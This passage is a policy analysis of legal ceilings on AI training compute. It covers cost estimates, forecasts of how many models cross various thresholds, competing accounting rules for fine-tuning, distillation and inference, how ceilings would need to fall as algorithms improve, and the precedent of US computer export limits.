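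The lower costs in the table are scaled up from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. The institute used October 2025 rental prices for Nvidia's B200 chip and assumed that developers would get half the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so the run would take about 120,000 chip-hours. Developers may get a lower speed in practice. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, puts the larger one at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and about 88,000 B200-hours, or about 190,000 hours for 10^24 FLOP. The higher costs use that rate.

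Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides a check on the table's rates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from benchmark scores, which would cost between $36 million and $54 million at the table's rates. None of these figures includes staff, data or failed experiments.

A small company with a million dollars to spend could break a ceiling of 10^24. To break a ceiling of 10^27, a company would have to secure enough chips as well as money. An Epoch AI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says such a run would take at least 200,000 chips, and probably more.

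MIRI also calculated how long a cheat would need. Its draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The team says that these would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI lists the H100's speed as 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so

16 × (9.89 × 10^14) = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.32 × 10^7 seconds, or 731 days

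This confirms the figure only if every chip runs at its full 16-bit speed for two years, which no real cluster does. The draft's notes reach the same speed by assuming that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's peak speed, and run at half that peak. The notes describe this as realistic but optimistic. At half the peak 16-bit speed, the run would take four years.

The same calculation shows why the ceiling could not be much lower. The 16 chips could reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so a ceiling at that level would require governments to track even smaller groups of chips. The team already doubts that governments could reliably find groups of 16.

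### How many models will cross the line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval), with a median of 165. The forecast assumes that no ban prevents any of them from being built.

They began by projecting the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This was a weighted average of 3.4, from a forecast made for *AI 2027*, and 6.3, from past data on training. They then assumed that developers would spend 40% of the total on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used roughly 90% of training compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying the assumptions.

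The method's 90% intervals contained the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because the researchers had fitted the method to data from the same years. Later counts are a better test. The researchers forecast 32 to 64 models above 10^25 by the end of 2025, with a median of 45. Epoch AI had found 33 by the middle of that year, so the forecast was on track.

Kumar and Manning's forecast looks less accurate for the largest models. Its median for the end of 2026 was 24 models above 10^26 and two above 10^27, whereas the public record shows three or four above 10^26 and none above 10^27. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. Developers may have trained many such models without disclosing their compute, or they may have trained fewer than forecast. Transformer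 reports that AI companies ran short of chips and found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, which interrupted the growth of pre-training.

On the median forecast, a worldwide ban above 10^25 FLOP from the start of 2027 would prevent nearly 90 models over two years.

Kumar and Manning also found that about 15 models a year would come within a factor of ten of the training compute of the largest model so far. A legislature that wanted a freeze could also set a relative limit, by forbidding any training run larger than the largest one completed before the law took effect. It would not have to choose a number, but it would have to find out how much compute that run had used, which companies often keep secret.

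### Models already above the line

If the ceiling were set below the frontier, some existing models would already exceed it. MIRI would let people keep using them, partly because developers have published the parameters of many such models and nobody can recall the copies. It would limit further training of any older model to 10^23 FLOP, to prevent large modifications.

This second limit is easier to evade. As the calculation for 16 chips shows, someone could reach it in about ten weeks on hardware that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. They could start from a model far more capable than any they could lawfully train from scratch.

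Letting old models continue would also favour the companies that own them. OpenAI could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, while a new competitor would be limited to about a thousandth of the compute used to train it. Companies that knew the starting date in advance would also have good reason to finish their largest training runs before it.

Aguirre largely avoided the problem by choosing a limit that no model had reached. But his prohibited tier covers deployment as well as training, so a model that passed 10^27 before such a law took effect could become illegal to operate.

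MIRI cites arms control to defend a limit below the existing maximum. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 led Washington and Moscow to retire more than four thousand warheads each. Governments could count ships and warheads and watch them being destroyed, but they cannot do this with copies of a published model. MIRI's treatment of existing models is closer to another of its examples, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons to hinder the development of larger warheads.

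### The charge that any number is arbitrary

The proposed limits are all round numbers, which suggests they are somewhat arbitrary, and no model becomes dangerous at exactly 10^24 FLOP. One commenter on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) post thought the existing thresholds in Europe and California reflected political feasibility more than safety analysis, and warned that MIRI's much lower figure would meet resistance for that reason.

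Some arbitrariness in the number is harmless. A cap of 140 or 160 kilotons would have served the test ban about as well as 150, and the parties needed a figure to avoid arguing about what counted as a large test. Similarly, a ceiling of 1.2 × 10^24 operations would have nearly the same effect as one of 10^24. Larger differences matter a great deal, because a ceiling of 10^24 prohibits million-dollar projects while one of 10^27 prohibits only billion-dollar ones.

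The precautionary reply is that not knowing the right number is a reason to choose a low one. The team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. This is a good argument for having a limit, but it is less helpful in choosing one, since Aguirre also appeals to the precautionary principle and arrives at a figure a thousand times higher. Legislators would have to judge how likely it is that a training run between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP would be catastrophic, and how far they trust liability and licensing to catch a dangerous model that a higher ceiling would allow.

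## What computation counts toward the limit

A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP does not by itself determine whether a model is legal, because different accounting methods give very different totals for the same model. DeepSeek-V3, for example, became famous for costing only about $6 million to train. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that this figure leaves out the cost of training R1, a stronger model whose outputs DeepSeek partly used to train V3. Under a ceiling, a disagreement like this affects who has broken the law, rather than just who has to file paperwork, as it would under a trigger threshold.

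The choice of which computation to count mattered less when European legislators were drafting the AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99% of total training compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI describes three problems that have arisen since. An operation spent on one kind of training can add far more ability than an operation spent on another. Labs also use a lot of compute for purposes other than training the model itself, such as producing its training data. And a finished model's abilities depend on its tools and on how much compute it uses when it runs. An accounting rule can include data production in the total, but it can't make all operations equally valuable or control what happens after training.

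### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning is the easiest item to include. California's SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). President Biden's executive order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommended counting it under that order once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, roughly the point at which they found a statistically significant gain in performance. The same exemption in a ceiling would raise the limit by up to 15%.

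The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model. If another company modifies the model, that company normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. A ceiling with this rule would have a gap, because one company could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another could add 2.9 × 10^24, for a total of 1.19 × 10^25, without either being responsible for the total. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning with far less than a third of the original compute has materially changed a model's abilities.

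Reinforcement learning is also easy to add to the total, but each operation can improve a model much more than other training operations do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% more compute to train than GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 48%. Part of the gain came from o1's longer reasoning before it answers, but Epoch AI believes spending the extra training compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

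A statute could give reinforcement learning extra weight, but nobody knows what the weight should be. According to Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), xAI used about 10^26 FLOP to post-train Grok 4 and seems to have gained little from it. A weight based on o1's gains from reinforcement learning would have greatly overstated Grok 4's ability.

### Learning from other models

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which another model has written. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating this data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget, according to Epoch AI. The European Commission counts this compute, including the compute used to generate data that the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

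The Commission exempts the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. A developer could therefore publish its synthetic data and then train on it without counting the compute used to generate it. Casper and colleagues would also exempt free public resources, but suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself released shortly before starting on the new model, for example within six months.

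In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", often by matching the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took 3% as much compute to train, according to Epoch AI. Most of the computation behind such a student went into training the teacher, and the European Commission's guidelines do not require developers to count it. Casper and colleagues think it should count, and note that an earlier draft of the guidelines included it.

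DLA Piper reads the final guidelines as requiring developers of distilled models to include the original model's compute. This reading looks wrong, because the annex expressly excludes the training of "parent" models used in distillation. But it has some support elsewhere in the text, where the Commission treats what a provider builds from its own pre-training run as one continuing model. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle their meaning. The question now has practical consequences because, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal information requests to providers three weeks later.

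Developers can also merge models by combining their parameters, which takes little computation. For a merged model, the European Commission adds up the compute used to train each of the original models. Combining models' answers instead of their parameters is harder to regulate. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes researchers who linked six openly available models and beat GPT-4o on one benchmark. They didn't need to train a new model, so a ceiling on training would not have applied.

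### Failed experiments and number formats

Developers run many experiments before a large training run. The European Commission does not count experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a project uses, including abandoned branches, because a narrower count is easier to manipulate, but they accept that basic research is hard to assign to one model. Counting experiments would also encourage a developer near the ceiling to skip small test runs, including some that might reveal a problem.

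Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, and would make developers justify each exemption in an itemised report. Under a ceiling, such exemptions would keep safety work from reducing the compute available for capability work, but they would also give developers a strong reason to describe capability work as safety work.

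The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. This rule is simple and avoids the problem in Miotti's treaty draft, which counted only 32-bit operations. An H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer that switches to 8-bit uses up its allowance in half the time. An inspector who knows only how many chips ran, and for how long, could therefore be wrong by a factor of two. SB 53 covers "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. Developers could argue that a ceiling copied from the European wording doesn't count integer arithmetic.

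The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10^25. That hardly matters for a notification duty, but a criminal statute would have to specify whether that developer is guilty.

### One student under three rules

Suppose the legal ceiling is 10^25 FLOP. A company trains a teacher model with 10^26 FLOP and uses it to generate training data for a student model, whose own training takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher has a trillion parameters and uses all of them for every token, so generating one token takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP.

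SB 53's method counts the student's original training and any later modifications. The definition, as Orrick describes it, doesn't mention generating data, so the total is 5 × 10^24 operations and the student is lawful.

Under the European Commission's method, the company counts the compute used to generate the data but not the compute used to train the teacher model. It has 5 × 10^24 FLOP left under the limit, enough to generate 2.5 trillion tokens, including any it discards. The student model is therefore lawful if the company generates a trillion tokens and uses them all, but illegal if it generates ten trillion and keeps the best trillion.

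Aguirre's method, in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, is the strictest. It uses a "causal graph" that includes every computation whose result could have changed the model's output, even in doubtful cases. An accountant would trace the graph back through any earlier models, stopping where a human had significantly changed the input. Trials that people discarded on their own judgment don't count. Because the computation used to train a teacher model is included, the student model exceeds the ceiling about tenfold.

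| Accounting rule | Total with 1 trillion tokens generated | Total with 10 trillion tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 5 × 10^24 FLOP: lawful | 5 × 10^24 FLOP: lawful |
| EU guidelines, private data | 7 × 10^24 FLOP: lawful | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP: illegal |
| EU guidelines, published data | 5 × 10^24 FLOP: lawful | 5 × 10^24 FLOP: lawful |
| Aguirre's causal graph | 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP: illegal | 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP: illegal |

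The last row assumes that software, not a person, chose which tokens to discard. As AI agents take over more research, they will make more of the choices between experiments, so more failed trials will count under Aguirre's rule.

The teacher exceeds 10^25 FLOP under all these rules, so the student's status matters mainly when the ban doesn't cover the teacher, perhaps because the company trained it before the law took effect or in another country. Harned describes a version of this under the AI Act, in which a company keeps a large teacher off the European market and sells only the student. That may not work even now. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act can cover models that a company uses only internally.

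Aguirre's rule closes the distillation gap, but it would be hard to apply. Much of the text on the web now comes from chatbots, and applying the rule strictly would require tracing the compute used to generate it. The rule also suits his own ceiling of 10^27, which the student stays well below, better than a ceiling of 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a simpler correction, assuming that reusing a model can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. Multiplying the student's compute by ten gives 5 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 ceiling, and nobody has to investigate the teacher. But ten is the maximum saving, so a fixed multiplier would also ban students that gained much less from their teachers.

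### Gaining ability after training

Neither SB 53's method nor the Commission's counts inference compute, the compute a finished model uses to answer its users. More inference compute lets a model reason for longer before answering, or many copies work on the same problem.

Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference compute can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. At the rates he cites, that much extra inference would match 81 to 10,000 times more training compute, so his factor of 1,000 is plausible. Pistillo and Villalobos are less optimistic, estimating that in mathematics and coding, saving a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in training compute usually takes 100,000 to a million times more inference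 compute.

Performance often stops improving after inference compute has grown a few hundredfold or a few thousandfold, though companies keep finding ways to go further. If each copy of a model needs 100 times more compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. A ceiling would therefore still slow the spread of a new ability through the economy, but it would do less to stop someone who needs only a few excellent answers, such as a person trying to make a biological weapon.

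Developers can also use inference to train models. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by using extra computation to search through possible moves, training its network to imitate the results of the search, and then repeating the process with the improved network. After 40 days, the network could play at a professional level without the search. If a language-model developer did something similar with a new student in each round, every student might stay below a ceiling that used the European Commission's counting rule, because its teacher's training wouldn't count. Aguirre's rule would add up the computation from all the rounds. Ord had seen no lab succeed with this method on language models by October 2025, and he thinks it might quickly stop producing gains.

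Ord and Epoch AI both still defend training compute as a filter. Ord expects the most capable models to keep using a lot of it, since they also benefit from extra inference. Epoch AI values it because developers can plan it and auditors can check it, but wants regulators to combine it with tests of ability. A ceiling alone would leave a model trained with 10^24 FLOP unexamined, however much inference compute its users gave it.

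### What the remedies would cost

Ord considers adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference compute. He warns that this would complicate the rules and make the threshold less clear. If a legal ceiling took this approach, the lower figure would in practice be the limit for nearly all leading models, because developers now train most of them to reason at length.

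Aguirre's separate limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies directly to running models. He defines the rate as the compute a system uses to produce its next output, divided by the time since the previous output.

A limit on computing speed has to define what counts as a single system. Aguirre suggests using the speed of the whole computing cluster as an approximation, but a cluster that answers a million customers separately could exceed 10^20 FLOP/s without devoting much compute to any of them. If the statute measured each conversation separately, a developer could divide a large task among thousands of copies. The drafters would have to treat copies that exchange results as one system and unrelated conversations as separate ones.

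Enforcement would also have to cover companies that run models but don't train them. Ord points out that developers can spread inference over many smaller data centres more easily than they can spread training, which makes inference harder for governments to monitor.

### Splitting a run between companies

If a ceiling applies to each developer separately, related companies can get around it by dividing the training between them. Under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, one subsidiary could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and pass it to another, which adds 9 × 10^24 more. Each subsidiary stays below the ceiling, but the finished model has been trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

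Casper and colleagues would prevent this by defining a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership. Companies could respond by cooperating informally, or one could publish a half-trained model for another to continue training. Drafters could avoid having to decide which companies are related by counting all the training that produced a model's parameters, whichever company did it.

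That would burden companies that modify other people's models, since they often don't know how much compute the original took. When that figure is missing, the European Commission lets a modifier compare its own compute with a third of the relevant legal threshold. Under a ceiling, this would bring back the gap between companies. A stricter statute could require anyone who supplies a model to disclose its cumulative compute, and forbid further large-scale training of a model without that record. Many published models have no such record, so companies would lose the right to develop them further even if the models were far below the ceiling.

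## Adjusting the limit as algorithms become more efficient

Better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models each year with the same amount of compute. A legislature that wants to hold capability steady therefore has to keep lowering its compute ceiling, and it needs some idea of how fast.

### Effective compute and the adjustment rule

Researchers combine compute and efficiency in a quantity called effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a run of C operations that takes place t years after the law begins has

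effective compute = C × g^t

Suppose the law starts with a ceiling of C₀. To stop the strongest lawful model from improving, the legislature has to keep C × g^t equal to C₀, so

ceiling after t years = C₀ ÷ g^t

With a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP and g = 3, the value people quote most often, g^t is 27 after three years. If the ceiling has not changed, a developer can then lawfully train a model as capable as one that would have required 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. To prevent that, the ceiling must fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

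The highest headline estimate is g = 60. At that rate, the ceiling would have to fall to 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP in three years. A single A100 chip running at full speed can perform that much computation in 41 hours.

If an agency lowers the ceiling every January and g is 3, a developer who trains in December gets almost three times the effective compute that legislators intended. To keep effective compute within the intended limit all year, the agency has to set the ceiling in January at the level it wants for December.

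### How fast efficiency improves

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of data becomes more valuable every year. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That corresponds to a g of 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2 to 6. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given accuracy falls at a similar rate, halving about every nine months according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

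The 2024 study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. It also assumes that all labs are equally skilled at any given date, which they are not. Parker Whitfill argues, in a critique reported by Epoch AI, that correcting this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

Later estimates use benchmarks, which are closer to what people want from a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, merged results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one capability score. They assumed that

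capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

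This result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. Using the Llama 2 family alone would give a g of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family alone would give 20. Overall, g ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The estimate of 60-fold a year comes from Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), a post on LessWrong. Scher took a series of benchmark scores and, for each one, found the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. The slope of the line through those models shows how fast the compute needed for that score is falling. The weighted average of the slopes is 57-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold. The slopes ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, which one commenter took as proof that the method was unreliable. The commenter also suspected that the result depended on two models that used unusually large amounts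 of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Without them, Scher got an average of 44-fold and the same median.

A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba makes a high rate of efficiency gains seem more plausible. One of its Qwen3 models beat a much larger Qwen2.5 model released about seven and a half months earlier, using roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a 40-fold reduction in training compute per year, but the newer model also reasons at length before answering, so extra inference compute offsets part of the saving.

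Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though it says its answer might change from day to day.

These figures partly measure different things. Scher measures the catch-up rate, which is how quickly developers can reproduce, with little compute, an ability that some model already has. These developers can use the stronger model to write training data, and they know that the goal is achievable. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to learn from. A legislature that wants to stop small groups from rebuilding a model it considers dangerous should use the catch-up rate. One that wants to keep everyone below an ability no model has yet reached needs the frontier rate, which is much harder to measure because it requires knowing what today's methods could do with far more compute than anyone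 has given them.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

The adjustment rule assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. The improvements they tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. When they included published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the combined reduction was less than 100-fold. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

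Most of the difference seems to come from scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began replacing an older design, the LSTM, in 2017, and its advantage grows with the size of the training run. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute that notable models used in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, the switch improved efficiency by a factor of 352. A better way to divide compute between model size and data contributed a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain, which was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

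The extrapolation is a long one, since the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, and the study ends in 2023, before reasoning models. If it holds, though, the adjustment rule needs a correction. Let f(C) be the factor by which a new method beats the old one for a run that would have taken C operations. To hold capability constant, the legislature sets

new ceiling = C₀ ÷ f(C₀)

If f is smaller for small runs, a low ceiling needs smaller cuts than a high one. MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 would then lose its effect more slowly than Aguirre's 10^27.

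More recent experiments also show slow progress at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han paired training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year. Better data contributed a factor of 12 over the period, and better models a factor of 3.7. The large contribution from data makes a ceiling less effective, because developers can clean and select text without a large training run. But Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm.

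*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay, estimates that gains from the learning algorithm itself, excluding the transformer, have been only about 30% a year since 2018. It attributes much of the rest to data and to engineering that makes chips run faster. Such engineering hardly affects a ceiling measured in FLOP, because a developer who finishes the same operations in half the time still uses the same amount of compute.

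Researchers may also behave differently under a ceiling than they have in the past. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because their runs were getting larger. Under a ceiling, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work well at scales below it, so g might rise at small scale just when the law relied on it being low.

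The table applies the simple rule to a ceiling that starts at 10^25 FLOP. The last column shows how long the ceiling would take to fall to 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI wants monitoring to begin.

| Yearly gain (g) | Source | Ceiling needed after 3 years | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han, small runs | 2.6 × 10^24 | 15 years |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 years |
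| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 (rounded) | 3.7 × 10^23 | 6 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 4 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^22 | 3 years |
| 60 | Scher's highest headline figure | 4.6 × 10^19 | 20 months |

At the lower rates, a legislature would have years to see how the law is working, but at the higher rates, the ceiling would begin to apply to university laboratories before the next election in many countries.

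### What researchers could still invent

If a ceiling also stopped researchers from finding better methods, g would drop to 1 and the limit could stay the same. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how likely that is. Peter Barnett's conclusion is inconvenient for his employer, MIRI, which wants a ceiling.

"Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models" lists 36 improvements to pre-training that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute researchers used for the paper that introduced each one. A cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, a few times 10^21 FLOP, would still have allowed about half of them, as would a rule limiting each research group to the computing power of eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no operations, in many cases because they were faster ways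 of doing the same arithmetic.

Barnett's cap is also much tighter than the ceilings in the main proposals, because it covers everything a researcher computes in a given period. Those ceilings cover one model at a time and start at 10^24 FLOP or higher, so they would have blocked far less of this research.

Half of the inventions may not account for half of the progress, and Barnett did not measure how useful each one was. The biggest, the transformer, would have fallen well under the cap. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind it used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. But an invention that works best at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers under a cap might unknowingly discard an invention as important as the transformer.

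The study also omits failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that closed labs keep secret, so it understates the compute that research consumed. But it may overstate how much compute research needs, because it doesn't account for how researchers would adapt if compute were scarce, for example by running smaller tests and giving up sooner on bad ideas.

Research is also using more compute. Excluding inventions that needed almost none, the compute used to develop each new one grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, a typical invention would require 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A ceiling that started at 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and fell threefold a year would be about 1.1 × 10^24 by then, so it might begin to restrict research directly. The comparison is rough because Barnett adds up the compute for all the experiments in a paper, while a ceiling would count each model separately.

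Algorithms would therefore keep getting more efficient in a country with a ceiling, because its researchers could continue most of their work and read what foreign researchers publish. The country would have to keep lowering its limit even if nobody there attempted another frontier training run.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants research restrictions alongside its ceiling, and these would also apply to permitted training runs. Developers of monitored models could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement, and inspectors would flag anything newer. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. Without them, he expects compute rules to become unworkable eventually, for example when a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous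 model.

### Who changes the number

Legislators often use a trigger threshold to pick out the few largest developers. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models, and officials come under pressure to raise it. They can also face pressure to lower it, as when Anthropic requested a lower threshold in 2026. A ceiling, by contrast, has to fall as algorithms become more efficient if it is to hold capability steady. Failing to update a ceiling is also more serious than the unnecessary paperwork an outdated trigger may create for some companies, because the ceiling gradually stops prohibiting what the legislature wanted to prohibit.

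The simplest method is a schedule in the statute, such as a cut of two-thirds every January. Developers can plan around it, and no official has to make an unpopular decision. But the legislature has to guess g in advance, and the error compounds. If it assumes g is 3 and the true value is 10, then after three years the law allows 37 times more effective compute than it should. If it assumes 10 and the true value is 2, the ceiling is 125 times too low after the same period. The statute also has to deal with training runs that are under way when the limit drops. If each run is held to the limit in force when it starts, companies will start long runs early and keep extending them. If it is held to the limit in force when it finishes, a lawful run can become illegal halfway through.

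A regulator can instead change the limit in response to evidence. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", taking account of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission makes these changes through delegated acts, binding rules that the European Parliament or the member governments can block.

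The wording suits a trigger but would be dangerous in a ceiling, because it allows the number to be raised as well as lowered. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since developers need less compute for the same abilities. But the state of the art also advances, and a regulator who wanted to single out the most advanced models could reasonably raise it. If the clause were copied into a ban, officials could relax the ban whenever the industry advanced. A drafter could avoid this by tying the limit to a fixed reference, such as the abilities of the best model on the day the law took effect.

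The third option is to require a new vote by the legislature. S.2938, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which, like a new law, requires both chambers and normally the president's signature. The bill also requires the Secretary to produce a plan that takes account of algorithmic efficiency and to update it at least once a year. The Secretary could therefore warn Congress every year that the threshold is out of date without Congress changing it.

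That delay may be tolerable in S.2938, which uses its threshold to determine who must take part in a testing programme. Under a ceiling, however, two years of inaction would let effective compute grow ninefold if g is 3 and a hundredfold if g is 10. Legislators could reverse the default so that the regulator's cut takes effect unless they vote it down, although a constitution may not let them delegate that much power.

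A legislature could also tie cuts in the ceiling to test results, so that nobody would have to predict g. The statute would name a reference level of ability, and the ceiling would fall whenever a developer reached that level with less compute. If the reference model took 10^25 FLOP and a new one matched it with 2 × 10^24, the ceiling would drop to 2 × 10^24. But the model that triggered the cut would already exist, and developers close to the trigger would have a reason to hide their best results. A developer that tuned its model to the tests could also trigger a cut without any real gain in ability.

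Test scores are noisy as well. Ho, Denain and colleagues used simulated data to check whether their combined score could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. With moderate noise, it detected the doubling within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate. Automatically cutting the legal limit in response would give it much more weight.

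A workable statute would probably combine these methods. A schedule could lower the ceiling without further action, a regulator could cut it faster if tests showed rapid progress, and only the legislature could slow the cuts.

### The precedent of computer export limits

The United States has already tried to keep a legal limit on computing power up to date. In the 1990s it restricted exports of fast computers that could help other countries design nuclear weapons or break codes. It set the limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which measures a machine's speed, so they resembled Aguirre's limit on running speed more than a ceiling on training.

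The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 required exporters to notify the government before they sold a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to a group of countries that included China, Russia and India. Officials then had ten days to object and demand a licence application. The president could change the threshold, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the change.

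Ordinary commercial computers soon exceeded the limit. President Clinton announced increases to 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999, 12,500 and then 28,000 in 2000, and 85,000 in January 2001. A year later, President Bush announced a limit of 190,000 MTOPS, which was 95 times the limit four years earlier. Congress had meanwhile shortened the waiting period to 60 days.

Foreign buyers could also get around the controls by linking many slower, uncontrolled computers into one powerful system. For this reason, the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective. The unit became outdated as well as the threshold, and in 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

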